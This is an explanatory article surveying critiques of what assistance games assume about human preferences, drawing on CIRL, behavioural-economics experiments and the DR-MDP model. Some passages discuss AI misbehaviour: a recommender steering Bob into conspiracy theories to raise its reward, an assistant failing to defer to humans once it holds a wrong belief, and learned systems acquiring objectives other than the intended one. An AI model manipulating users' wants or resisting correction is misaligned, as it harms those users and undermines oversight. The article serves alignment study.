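# Critiques of what assistance games assume about humans

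## What does an assistance game assume about the human?

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work together towards the person's goal, but only the person knows what that goal is. It is a game in the game-theory sense that two players choose actions, and each player's payoff depends on what both do. The players are called H, for the human, and R, for the robot, though R may be software. H and R receive the same payoff, but R has to work out from H's behaviour what that payoff depends on. Researchers use the model to study the alignment problem, which is the problem of how to build AI systems that do what people want. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell has made assistance games the formal core of his proposal for "provably beneficial" AI.

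Assistance games are a response to the problem that people are bad at stating objectives. In a textbook example, a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for an alternative to writing the objective down. The obvious candidate was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning is given a reward function, a rule that scores what happens, and searches for behaviour that scores highly. IRL works in the other direction, looking for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. A robot could use it to infer what people want from watching them, and then act on that.

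A robot that applied IRL literally would adopt the reward function it inferred from watching its owner, so if she made coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. This is easily fixed by always making H's reward R's objective, so that learning only makes R better at serving it. A deeper fault is that IRL assumes the person carries out her task efficiently, as if no robot were there. Someone who wants a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare supplies are, let it try, and put up with some bad coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the person a player who can teach, whereas a similar 2014 model by Fern and colleagues treated her as part of the environment.

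Russell turned the idea into three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restated them in a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He wrote them as guidance for developers, not as code. In his Alignment Newsletter summary of the book, Rohin Shah matches each principle to a part of the game. "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences" corresponds to the shared payoff. "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are" corresponds to only H knowing the reward. The remaining principle is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences, so R must learn from what H does. An earlier version in Russell's conference slides (2017) used "values" instead of "preferences". Russell expects such a machine to ask questions, act cautiously and, under certain conditions, let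 people switch it off.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues build the game from the following pieces.

- S is the set of world states. A state records the situation (which cups are clean, whether the pot is on the heating plate) but not H's wants.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to H and to R. The two sets can differ.
- T is the transition rule. It gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
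- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, is the true one. It stays the same for the whole game, and only H observes it.
- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward function, which turns a state, a pair of actions and θ into a number. Both players receive that number.
- P₀ is the prior, a probability distribution over the starting state and θ. Both players know it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward today.

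Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a θ from the prior. At every step H and R see the current state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and collect the same reward, and the world moves to its next state. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions. H's policy may use θ and everything that has happened so far, while R's can use only what has happened so far. The value of a pair of policies is the total discounted reward that the pair can expect:

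E[ Σ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

The formula doesn't directly reward H for teaching or R for learning, but both happen in good play because they raise the shared reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and R's belief, meaning the probabilities R currently gives to the different values of θ, so R doesn't need to track the whole history.

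### Paperclips and staples

Their smallest example shows why a person might behave differently in front of a robot. H and R make office supplies. H first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. R then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the game ends. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple is worth 1 − θ. R initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so that H likes staples very slightly better. If H ignores R, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1.00. R assumes she is ignoring it, so it infers only that θ is below one half. Its belief is now spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Since R will learn nothing more about θ, it does best to act as if θ were 0.25. At that value, ninety staples are worth 67.5 and fifty of each are worth 50, so R makes ninety staples. But at H's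 actual θ of 0.49, ninety staples are worth 45.9, less than the 50 she would have got from fifty of each.

| H makes | Worth to H | R then makes | Worth to H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If R had seen no demonstration, it would have kept its prior mean of 0.5 and made fifty of each, so H's sincere demonstration left her worse off than giving none. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 now and gains 4.1 later, provided R infers from the mixed pair that she values both items almost equally. In the optimal solution, H makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The lower limit is where the value of making only staples, 92(1 − θ), falls to 51, the value of the mixed strategy at any θ.

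An R that assumes expert demonstrations therefore gives H a reason to stop providing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a larger problem, in which H steers a robot around a grid while R watches, and R then takes over. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, R did better after a demonstration designed to teach than after an expert one. An algorithm played H, so the experiment shows what a person would gain by teaching well, but not whether people teach this way.

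### What comes with the definition

The definition alone assumes that θ never changes and that H knows it from the start. It also assumes that both players receive identical payoffs, and that both know how the world responds to their actions and how likely each value of θ was at the outset.

In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell called the assumption that H observes a fixed θ "wrong but perhaps useful". His defence of it depends on what θ represents. If θ is something like a person's overall welfare, it may well be fixed, but it is doubtful that anyone observes it, and its relationship to behaviour may be extremely complicated. If θ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour are more reasonable, but θ changes. It is hard to find an interpretation of θ that makes it both fixed and obvious to the person.

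Each of these two assumptions can be relaxed on its own. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) let H discover what she likes by trying things, as someone who had never tasted tea or coffee would have to. In their simulations, R could help most such learners, but an R that assumed H already knew her preferences could do worse than no assistance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let θ differ from one round to the next. But the sequence of θs is fixed before play begins, so R's actions cannot affect what H will want. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that learning has fundamental limits when θ can depend on earlier rounds.

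Russell contrasts the identical payoffs in an assistance game with the relationship between employer and employee. Employers have to design incentives because employees have desires of their own, whereas "the robot has no interests of its own".

### What solving the game adds

None of this specifies what H will do. R needs an assumption about how H's actions depend on θ, and the assumption modellers choose determines how clever H has to be.

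The 2016 paper is mainly about the optimal joint policy, the pair of policies with the highest value. H follows her half of the pair, knowing how R will interpret each thing she might do and choosing accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this pair is the best H and R could do if they coordinated perfectly before H observed θ, and that nobody can program a real person to follow her half. Where several pairs are equally good, H may act on one and R on another. When Filan asked how to think about equilibria in these games, Hadfield-Menell answered "Carefully". He values them mainly as limits on what R can learn, because if R would remain ignorant of something even under ideal play, the two need more interaction before anyone deploys R.

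Ananthakrishnan and colleagues do not require the advance agreement. Their H and R start with no common language and learn to coordinate over many rounds. In the long run, they achieve at least 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the reward that the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. However, H must still follow a learning algorithm designed for the purpose, which may not be easier for a person than agreeing in advance.

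Other researchers fix H's behaviour in advance with a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each human action for each θ. They then compute R's best response, which is the policy with the highest value if H follows that rule. IRL is the special case in which H acts as if alone. H no longer has to teach well or even act sensibly, but R's performance depends on how accurately the model describes H.

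The most common human model is Boltzmann rationality. Let Q(s, a; θ) be the reward H can expect, now and later, from taking action a in state s. Then

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ that H could take. Better actions are exponentially more likely, and β sets how reliably H picks them. At β = 0 H chooses at random; as β grows without limit H always chooses a best action. Take H's first move in the office-supplies game, with θ at 0.49, and count only its immediate worth. With β at 1, the three options come out at about 34, 33 and 33 percent, so R would learn almost nothing from watching. With β at 100, H makes two staples 87 percent of the time, one of each 12 percent and two paperclips less than 2 percent. Economists and cognitive scientists use the same rule, as *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative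 Games* (2021) points out. It is one way to give up the perfectly rational H of 2016, an assumption that Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also relaxed when they found a faster method for solving the game.

The formula leaves open whether Q counts R's reaction, and this can matter more than β. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks, in which H wants one of two shapes, A or B. At one point, a block placed at the side is right for either shape, while a block placed on top is right only for B. If H has a very high β and acts as if she were alone, she always places the block at the side when she wants A, and half the time when she wants B. When R sees the side block, its probability for A rises from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b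 was below one third, the new probability is still below one half, so R finishes B. A block on top would only have made R more confident in B, so an H who wants A has no move that gets it. If H instead chooses with R's reaction in mind, and R expects her to, the side block can mean A.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a rule and other human models predict what people do in a version of Minecraft where an assistant helps a player build a house without having seen the plan. They used 18 recorded sessions from five players. A simulated player that approximates Boltzmann rationality had a prediction error of 12.2, compared with about 1.9 for a model trained to imitate the players. The simulated player also built too fast, finishing 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25 percent. The test covered one task and very few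 people, and some of the error may come from the approximation. For later tests with real players, Laidlaw and colleagues used an assistant trained on a human model that combined imitation with planning. Those players needed significantly fewer actions to build their houses with the assistant than alone.

### Who objects to what

Critics have challenged nine assumptions. Some are part of the game's definition, and others come from the model of the human or from how people want to use the game.

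1. H has a coherent reward function for R to learn. Behavioural scientists and philosophers doubt this, and Russell's own book, in Rohin Shah's summary, raises the possibility that a person's experiencing self and remembering self want different things.
2. H's wants stay the same, and R does not shape them. Russell (2020), in *Progress Report*, concedes the objection himself: machines that assume stable preferences could end up freely modifying them.
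3. H's behaviour reveals her wants in spite of her mistakes. Shah thinks that a model relating preferences to behaviour would be extremely hard to get completely right.
4. R's human model is close enough to the truth. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report a worry among alignment researchers that an R which expects teaching may be more sensitive to errors about whether H intends to teach.
5. R's uncertainty will make it defer to H, even an H who sometimes errs. The alignment researchers Ryan Carey and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that deference fails once R holds a wrong belief about the reward or has nothing left to learn.
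6. H and R know what game they are playing, and R's prior includes the truth. Hadfield-Menell traces many failures to features of human value that are missing from the system altogether.
7. H, R and the world are separate things. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, object that a real machine is part of its environment, which can interfere with the machine's own computations.
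8. R's payoff really is H's payoff. Shah objects that choosing the right objective may not be enough, because a system that comes out of a learning process can acquire a different one.
9. Satisfying H's preferences is the right aim for a machine. Some philosophers reject this view, known as preferentism, and hold that preferences do not capture everything people value.

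## Do people have a reward function to be learned?

R can learn H's reward function only if H has one, and many behavioural scientists and philosophers doubt that people do.

A reward function scores outcomes with real numbers. Real numbers have a fixed order, so a person whose preferences match the scores must rank the outcomes in that order. At any given moment, that person's preferences have the following properties.

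- Completeness: of any two outcomes, she prefers one or values both exactly equally.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.
- Context independence: her ranking of A and B stays the same however someone describes them, and whether she answers by choosing or by naming a price.

The game scores policies by their expected reward, which also restricts how H can feel about risk. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, by the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), describes a standard case, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 percent chance of $500,000 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet the same people prefer a 10 percent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 percent chance of $500,000. Let nothing be worth 0, the smaller prize u and the larger prize v. The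 first preference implies u > 0.10v + 0.89u, or 0.11u > 0.10v. The second implies 0.10v > 0.11u, so no values of u and v are consistent with both preferences.

A contradiction like this doesn't refute the game on its own, because a human model can allow for mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality, H sometimes picks the worse option, but her errors are random deviations from a fixed ranking. Sceptics have to show that people's inconsistencies are not errors of this kind.

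### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked whether people rank bets the same way when they choose between them as when they price them one at a time. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, and the risky bet had a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. The two bets pay almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94).

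In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safe bet, 127 of the students asked more for the risky one. Indifference doesn't explain this, because the students had rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted.

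Random error doesn't explain it either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each person has one true ranking of a pair and sometimes misreports it. Let p be the probability that she truly values the safe bet more, r the probability of an error when she chooses, and s the probability of an error when she names prices. The probability that she chooses the safe bet but prices the risky one higher is then

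p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

and the probability of the opposite reversal is

pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

To fit the data, p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.27 or more in each of the three experiments, but its maximum is 0.25, at p = 0.5. The two formulas are also equal at p = 0.5, so reversals in both directions should be equally common, but they were not.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced risky bet higher | Chose risky bet, priced safe bet higher |
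|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real payouts | 32.1% | 4.8% |

The 14 students in the last experiment played their bets on a roulette wheel for money. They considered every pair and every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final round. Eleven still reversed at least some of their preferences. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, a later study by Lichtenstein and Slovic, found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

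After the roulette experiment, the researchers tried to persuade the eleven students to change their answers. In an interview transcript published by Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student chose a safe bet over a risky one three times, but his final prices were 550 points for the risky bet and 400 for the safe one. Someone could exploit this by selling him the risky bet for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the same trades could then be repeated. Six of the eleven students changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing about this scheme, known as a money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers expressed how they felt.

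Lichtenstein and Slovic think people process the same bet differently when they price it than when they choose between bets. To set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little. When they choose, they have no such starting point and can compare the bets feature by feature.

An R that assumes Boltzmann rationality would therefore learn one ranking from H's choices and the opposite ranking from her prices. If it saw both, it would conclude that she hardly minds which bet she gets, which is not what the students reported. A better human model could include the habit of overpricing large prizes. There is some reason to treat the prices as the mistake here, since students in the first experiment asked on average $3.56 more for the risky bets than their expected value. Often, though, nothing shows which of two conflicting answers is the mistake.

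### Valuations with no right answer

Infante and colleagues discuss an experiment with coffee mugs by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler. Students who could choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given a mug and then asked at what price they would sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups faced the same decision, whether to go home with a mug or with money. The likely explanation is that losing a mug feels worse than gaining one feels good. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier shown a similar framing effect with public-health programmes. People tend to favour a safe programme when they read how many lives it saves, and a gamble when they read how many people die, although the outcomes are identical. It is hard to see why the framing should double the value of a mug, but R can't tell from these answers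 whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 too high.

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec used an obviously irrelevant number to change how much people would pay for goods. They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth would pay an average of $16 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the highest fifth would pay $56. But their valuations were still orderly, in that more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

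Ariely and colleagues explain both findings by supposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices rather than a single price. Suppose someone would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. She might say yes or no if asked whether she would pay $25 for the ordinary wine. If she says yes, she must value the rare wine at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers fit together because she remembers the earlier one. On this view, people construct their preferences when a question requires it, and the first answer in a new area has the most influence. In another experiment, 44 students considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for listening to three unpleasant sounds. Some students saw the amounts in rising order and others in falling order. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts, yet those who had started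 at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who had started at 90 asked for 63.

This is a problem for an R that learns from behaviour, because R would take consistent behaviour as evidence of a reward function. If R began watching after the first answer, it would see steady, sensible trade-offs and could not tell that they depended on an accident. R might even cause the accident by asking the first question, in which case R would have produced part of what it learned about H's wants.

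R could use the stable part of the students' answers to safely assume that H would rather have the keyboard than the trackball. But to decide whether to spend $40 of her money on the keyboard, R would need to know how much she would pay for it, which is the part of the answers that the social security numbers influenced.

### Does experience settle it?

The economist Charles Plott, who with David Grether brought preference reversals to economists' attention in 1979, offered a more hopeful explanation. He hypothesized that people have stable preferences but need practice and real incentives to discover them, so they can be expected to give strange answers when a task is new to them.

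The results of Ariely and colleagues count against a simple version of this. They played 132 people an unpleasant sound, asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others for 50, and then had everyone say, nine times, how much they would need to be paid to hear it at different lengths. People asked for more money for longer sounds, but those who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average and those who had started with 10 asked for about 40. The gap did not close over the nine trials. It also persisted in an auction, where people bid in groups of six to eight and the three lowest bidders heard the sound and received the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within each group moved closer together, but towards a level that depended on the group's starting number. Groups that had started with a dollar earned 59 cents per sound on average, compared with 8 cents for groups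 that had started with 10 cents.

Sessions of about 25 minutes with an odd noise are a weak test of what years of experience can do. Someone who has bought coffee every morning for a decade may well know what it is worth to her, and a reward function could describe that preference well. Plott's hypothesis applies less well to careers, marriages or medical treatment, where people get few attempts and may never find out how the alternative would have gone. A capable assistant could also do a great deal of good or harm in these decisions.

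### When neither option is better

In all these experiments people gave an answer, even if a different question would have produced another. But sometimes a person has no preference to report. Suppose H is deciding whether to become a nurse or a carpenter and, after long thought, prefers neither. If she valued the two careers equally, as a modeller might conclude, adding $100 a year to the nurse's salary would make her prefer nursing, but few people in her position would find that it did. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

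A reward function cannot represent her preferences. It would give nursing a number, r(N), and carpentry a number, r(C). Since she prefers neither, r(N) must equal r(C). Since she would rather have an extra $100 than not, r(N + $100) must be greater than r(N), and therefore greater than r(C). But then she would have to prefer the better-paid nursing job to carpentry, and she doesn't. Any scale that gives each option a single number leads to the same contradiction.

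R's uncertainty about θ doesn't solve the problem. Every θ in its prior ranks the two careers, and R maximizes expected reward over that prior. If the careers have equal expected reward, R will steer H into nursing for the sake of $100.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call such a pair of options a preferential gap. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They cite experimental evidence that people have incomplete preferences, and argue that the gaps arise because people can't always weigh their values against each other. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 alignment papers and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. However, they sampled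 papers on human feedback and AI assistants, not on assistance games.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving each option several numbers. Suppose H cares about pay, in thousands of dollars, and independence, on a scale of 10. Nursing might score (50, 6) and carpentry (45, 8). If H prefers one option to another only when it is at least as good on both counts and better on at least one, the raise makes nursing (50.1, 6), which beats the old nursing job but still doesn't beat carpentry. This fits the example, but R no longer has a single total to maximise. It may find several policies that no other policy beats, and would then need either a further rule for choosing among them or a decision from H. Asking her wouldn't uncover a preference she already had, but it would leave the choice with her.

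### The rational agent inside

Behavioural economists face a problem like R's when they advise on policies meant to benefit people whose choices depend on framing. A common approach is to treat the effects of framing as errors and work out what each person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification and defends it. Infante and colleagues argue that the approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that keeps it from acting on them.

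Infante and colleagues argue that a planner who purifies people's preferences in order to help them needs a standard that doesn't shift with the framing, because otherwise the framing she picked would determine what counted as helping. So she has to assume that the purified preferences are independent of context. She also wants to help people as they themselves would judge it, so these preferences must be a person's own judgements, and their consistency can't come from some objective fact about what is good for that person. Each person must then have a way of reasoning that produces consistent preferences when nothing interferes. Infante and colleagues object that the economists who rely on this reasoning never say what it is or how it works.

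Infante and colleagues illustrate the gap with a cafeteria where customers, including Joe, tend to take whatever food is most prominent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a vast memory, perfect self-control and all published information. Nothing in that list guarantees that he would ignore the position of the cream cake. Joe hasn't miscalculated or forgotten anything when he takes the cake at the front, so there may be no error for SuperReasoner to correct. They accept that some choices are plain mistakes, such as a household picking the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity. The tariffs can be ranked by price whatever anyone thinks, but there is no such ranking for mugs or cakes.

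An assistance game divides H in the same way, with θ as the inner agent's preferences and the human model as the shell. Under Boltzmann rationality, the shell only adds random slips. More realistic biases would make the shell thicker, but R would still look for a consistent θ underneath and act on it. In *Human Compatible*, Russell likewise says machines should "reverse-engineer" human behaviour to reach the underlying preferences, "to the extent that they exist". His example is Lee Sedol, the Go champion who played losing moves against the program AlphaGo. Those moves don't show that he wanted to lose, because he couldn't calculate far enough ahead. This inference works because the rules of Go determine who has won, much as prices rank the tariffs. The example gives little guidance on what to infer from someone who values a mug at both $3.12 and $7.12.

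One reply is that purifying a person's preferences doesn't require a hidden reasoner who already holds the purified version. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, separates procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, purifying her preferences means asking what a coherent version of them would look like. This removes the psychological implausibility, but R still has to pick a version. Valuing the mug at $3.12 in both situations is coherent, but so is valuing it at $7.12, and if nothing about H favors either value, R's prior will determine which one it picks.

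### Russell's answer

In a passage headed "Do Humans Really Have Preferences?", Russell answers yes, at least on a large scale. He says people would rather avoid extinction in the near future, or a life as a battery for machines. He concedes that it is much less clear how they want their lives to go in detail.

Russell attributes much of people's uncertainty about their preferences to ignorance. He doesn't know whether he would prefer to eat durian, which some people love and others compare to sewage, because he has never tasted it. But there is a fact about whether he would, and a machine that knew enough about his genes might learn it before he did. Sometimes people can't do the necessary calculation, as when Russell can't say which of two Go positions he prefers. Often the options are too vague, as when a school leaver has to choose between "librarian" and "coal miner" while knowing little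 about either life. The research on people who discover their own tastes has shown that R can allow for this kind of uncertainty.

For these reasons, Russell defines preferences over whole future lives and treats simple choices only as indirect evidence of them. He imagines a person who experiences compressed films of two possible futures and then says which they would rather live. He thinks that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before the films ended.

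This is a good answer to the experiments on bets and keyboards, which concern small decisions that people made quickly. It also suggests that, in the case of the nurse and the carpenter, H may prefer one career but be unable to tell which. But someone could watch both films to the end and still prefer neither, even if one of them included an extra $100. Russell claims that there is a clear answer only in many cases, whereas a reward function requires one in every case. The viewer of the films also resembles SuperReasoner. She has all the information she could want, but her verdict might still depend on the order in which she watched them.

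An experiment by Kahneman, which Russell also describes, makes this worry more concrete. People held a hand in painfully cold water, once for 60 seconds at 14°C and once for 60 seconds at 14°C followed by 30 seconds at 15°C. The great majority said they would rather repeat the longer version, although it included all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Kahneman distinguishes an experiencing self, for whom the longer version is worse, from a remembering self, who prefers it. Someone who judges a life after seeing a film of it relies on the remembering self, and it isn't obvious that R should too.

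### Helping a rainforest

Assistance games assume that H has a reward function. The alignment researcher Alex Flint has raised the possibility that R could help her without this assumption. He asks how a machine could assist a rainforest. Its plants and animals spend much of their energy competing with one another, so it is hard to see the forest as having a unified objective. Yet clearing the trees or releasing an artificial pathogen would clearly harm it, and preventing these things would protect it. Flint argues that people, too, are only approximately agents with objectives. Describing them this way is useful at a certain level of detail but becomes inaccurate on closer inspection.

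Rohin Shah agreed that this would be a sound criticism of a plan to run the optimal strategies of the 2016 game literally. But he saw the dependence on agents as a feature of the existing mathematics, and he wouldn't be surprised if researchers could extend it to optimising systems. Flint had used this term for anything that tends towards certain states from many starting points, even when disturbed along the way. A tree is an example, since it reliably takes in water and nutrients and produces fruit and seeds. Helping a tree means making it more successful at this. Shah also thought that, with something even roughly like an agent, it shouldn't be too hard to do some good and avoid massive harm. Flint found the extension plausible and encouraging, but he leaned towards doing without models of agents altogether, though he admitted he didn't know how.

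Shah's proposal handles the easy cases well, because almost any account of what a forest or a person tends towards will count wholesale destruction as harm. It has more trouble when two kinds of help conflict. A gardener can prune a tree for more fruit or for a longer life, and the tree's tendencies may not determine how much fruit is worth how much lifespan. A reward function would specify that trade-off, but trade-offs are also the part of people's preferences that Ariely and colleagues could shift by prompting people with their social security numbers.

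## What if people's wants change, or the assistant changes them?

Someone who has a coherent reward function today may have a different one next year. The 2016 definition of an assistance game rules this out by describing the reward parameters as "static". *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is worried about her health and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future orders she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells the assistant to forget that and help her order fast food, so it cannot follow both her earlier wishes and her present ones.

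An R that treats θ as static can't represent a change in what Alice wants. Suppose Alice follows the Boltzmann rule and chooses from the same menu every day. R updates its belief by multiplying the probabilities of her choices, so their order makes no difference. Ten salads followed by ten burgers leave R with the same belief as salads and burgers on alternate days. R would conclude that she hardly minds which she eats, although she may have had a firm preference every day.

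Ananthakrishnan and colleagues already let θ vary, but only where R can't affect it. The harder case is where R can. An assistant that someone talks to every day will probably have some effect on what she wants, and R can then raise its reward either by giving H what she wants or by getting her to want something that is easier to provide.

### Letting θ move

Carroll and Foote's co-authors include Russell and Anca Dragan, who also worked on the 2016 paper. Their model is the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent acts in a changing world and collects a reward at each step. A DR-MDP keeps the states, the actions and the set Θ, but changes two things.

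- The transition rule becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). It gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person's reward parameter moves to θ′, given the present state, the present θ and the machine's action a.
- There is a separate reward function r_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ. It records how someone with that θ would rate the step from s to s′, including steps that happen while she has a different θ.

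Only the machine, R, acts in this model. θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects her ratings, including her beliefs, moods and preferences. R knows θ and how each action would change it, which no real machine does. Carroll and colleagues argue that this unrealistic assumption strengthens their conclusion, because any remaining difficulty can't be due to R's ignorance.

For each θ the person could come to have, some policy is best when every step is scored with r_θ. If the same policy is best for every such θ, R can follow it. If not, the problem has what Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity, which means R can't act well until someone decides whose evaluation counts.

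### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, in which case he keeps his original views or returns to them. The payoffs below come from a second example that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical.

| Rated by | R does nothing | R shows conspiracy theories |
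|---|---|---|
| Bob's original wants | 10 | −100 |
| Bob's wants as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants to see it always. The best policies for the two Bobs have nothing in common, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

A natural proposal is to judge each step by the wants Bob holds at that step, since he is the one living through it. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. Over n steps, doing nothing earns 10n. Showing conspiracy theories every time costs 100 at the first step, when Bob still has his original wants, and earns 100 at each step after that, for a total of 100(n − 2). With two steps, R does better to leave him alone, by 20 to 0. With three, it does better to convert him, by 100 to 30, and with ten the difference is 800 to 100. (A table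 in the paper's appendix lists this influence as optimal at every horizon, but the payoffs don't support that for one or two steps.)

Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning optimise something close to real-time reward, because they treat a click as the reward and users click according to what they want at that moment. These systems can influence users without their designers intending it, because the way users change is part of the environment that the system learns to exploit.

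A defender of real-time reward could object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, the original Bob should rate the first step far below −100, low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and the two would go on outbidding each other without end. They also show that real-time reward can go against a person's wishes even when her original and altered wants agree. Suppose she rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0 with her original wants, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 with altered wants. She prefers inaction either way. Over three steps, inaction earns 15 in real-time reward, while influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because her altered self rates both options higher.

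This argument depends on whether the ratings of different selves share a scale. If a rating of 25 meant that she was five times as well off as at 5, one might want R to change her despite her objections. But R has only the numbers that a learning method produced at different times, and nothing guarantees that they are comparable.

### Adding θ to the state

A new model for this may seem unnecessary. A state is supposed to contain everything that matters to the reward, so a modeller could add θ to the state and keep a single, fixed reward function, r(s, θ, a, s′, θ′).

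The modeller still has to choose which reward parameter scores each step. At the step where Bob converts, θ is his original reward parameter and θ′ is his new one. If θ determines the reward, the step is worth −100 and the model is equivalent to real-time reward. If θ′ determines it, the step is worth 100, and converting Bob is optimal even when there is only one step. The larger state allows either choice without favouring one. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result. For any rule that scores a complete history of states, actions and θs, there is an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward function and the same optimal policies, provided that each of its states records the whole history so far. A fixed reward function can therefore represent any answer to the question of whose evaluation counts, but it doesn't determine which answer to use.

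Hadfield-Menell suggests that θ may be fixed if it stands for a person's overall welfare. A fixed welfare function would have to include the right way to weigh Bob's earlier and later wants. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a function exists for every person, and argue that R couldn't learn it even if it did. R would need either a complete account of how people's feedback departs from their true welfare, or feedback given under ideal conditions, where people are fully informed and impartial, and people never reach those conditions.

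A second example, with the same payoffs as Bob's, suggests that no general formula will give the answer. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has more energy she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to Bob's recommender, yet any rule based only on the payoffs must treat the two cases alike. A fuller description could distinguish them, for example by recording that Bob's new wants depend on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept this, but expect that getting all the morally relevant information will be very hard in practice.

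### The would-be poet

R could instead judge everything by what H wants at the start. This looks safer, since converting Bob would then earn only −100s. A machine does roughly the same thing when it uses IRL to learn a reward function from someone's demonstrations and then pursues it for a long time.

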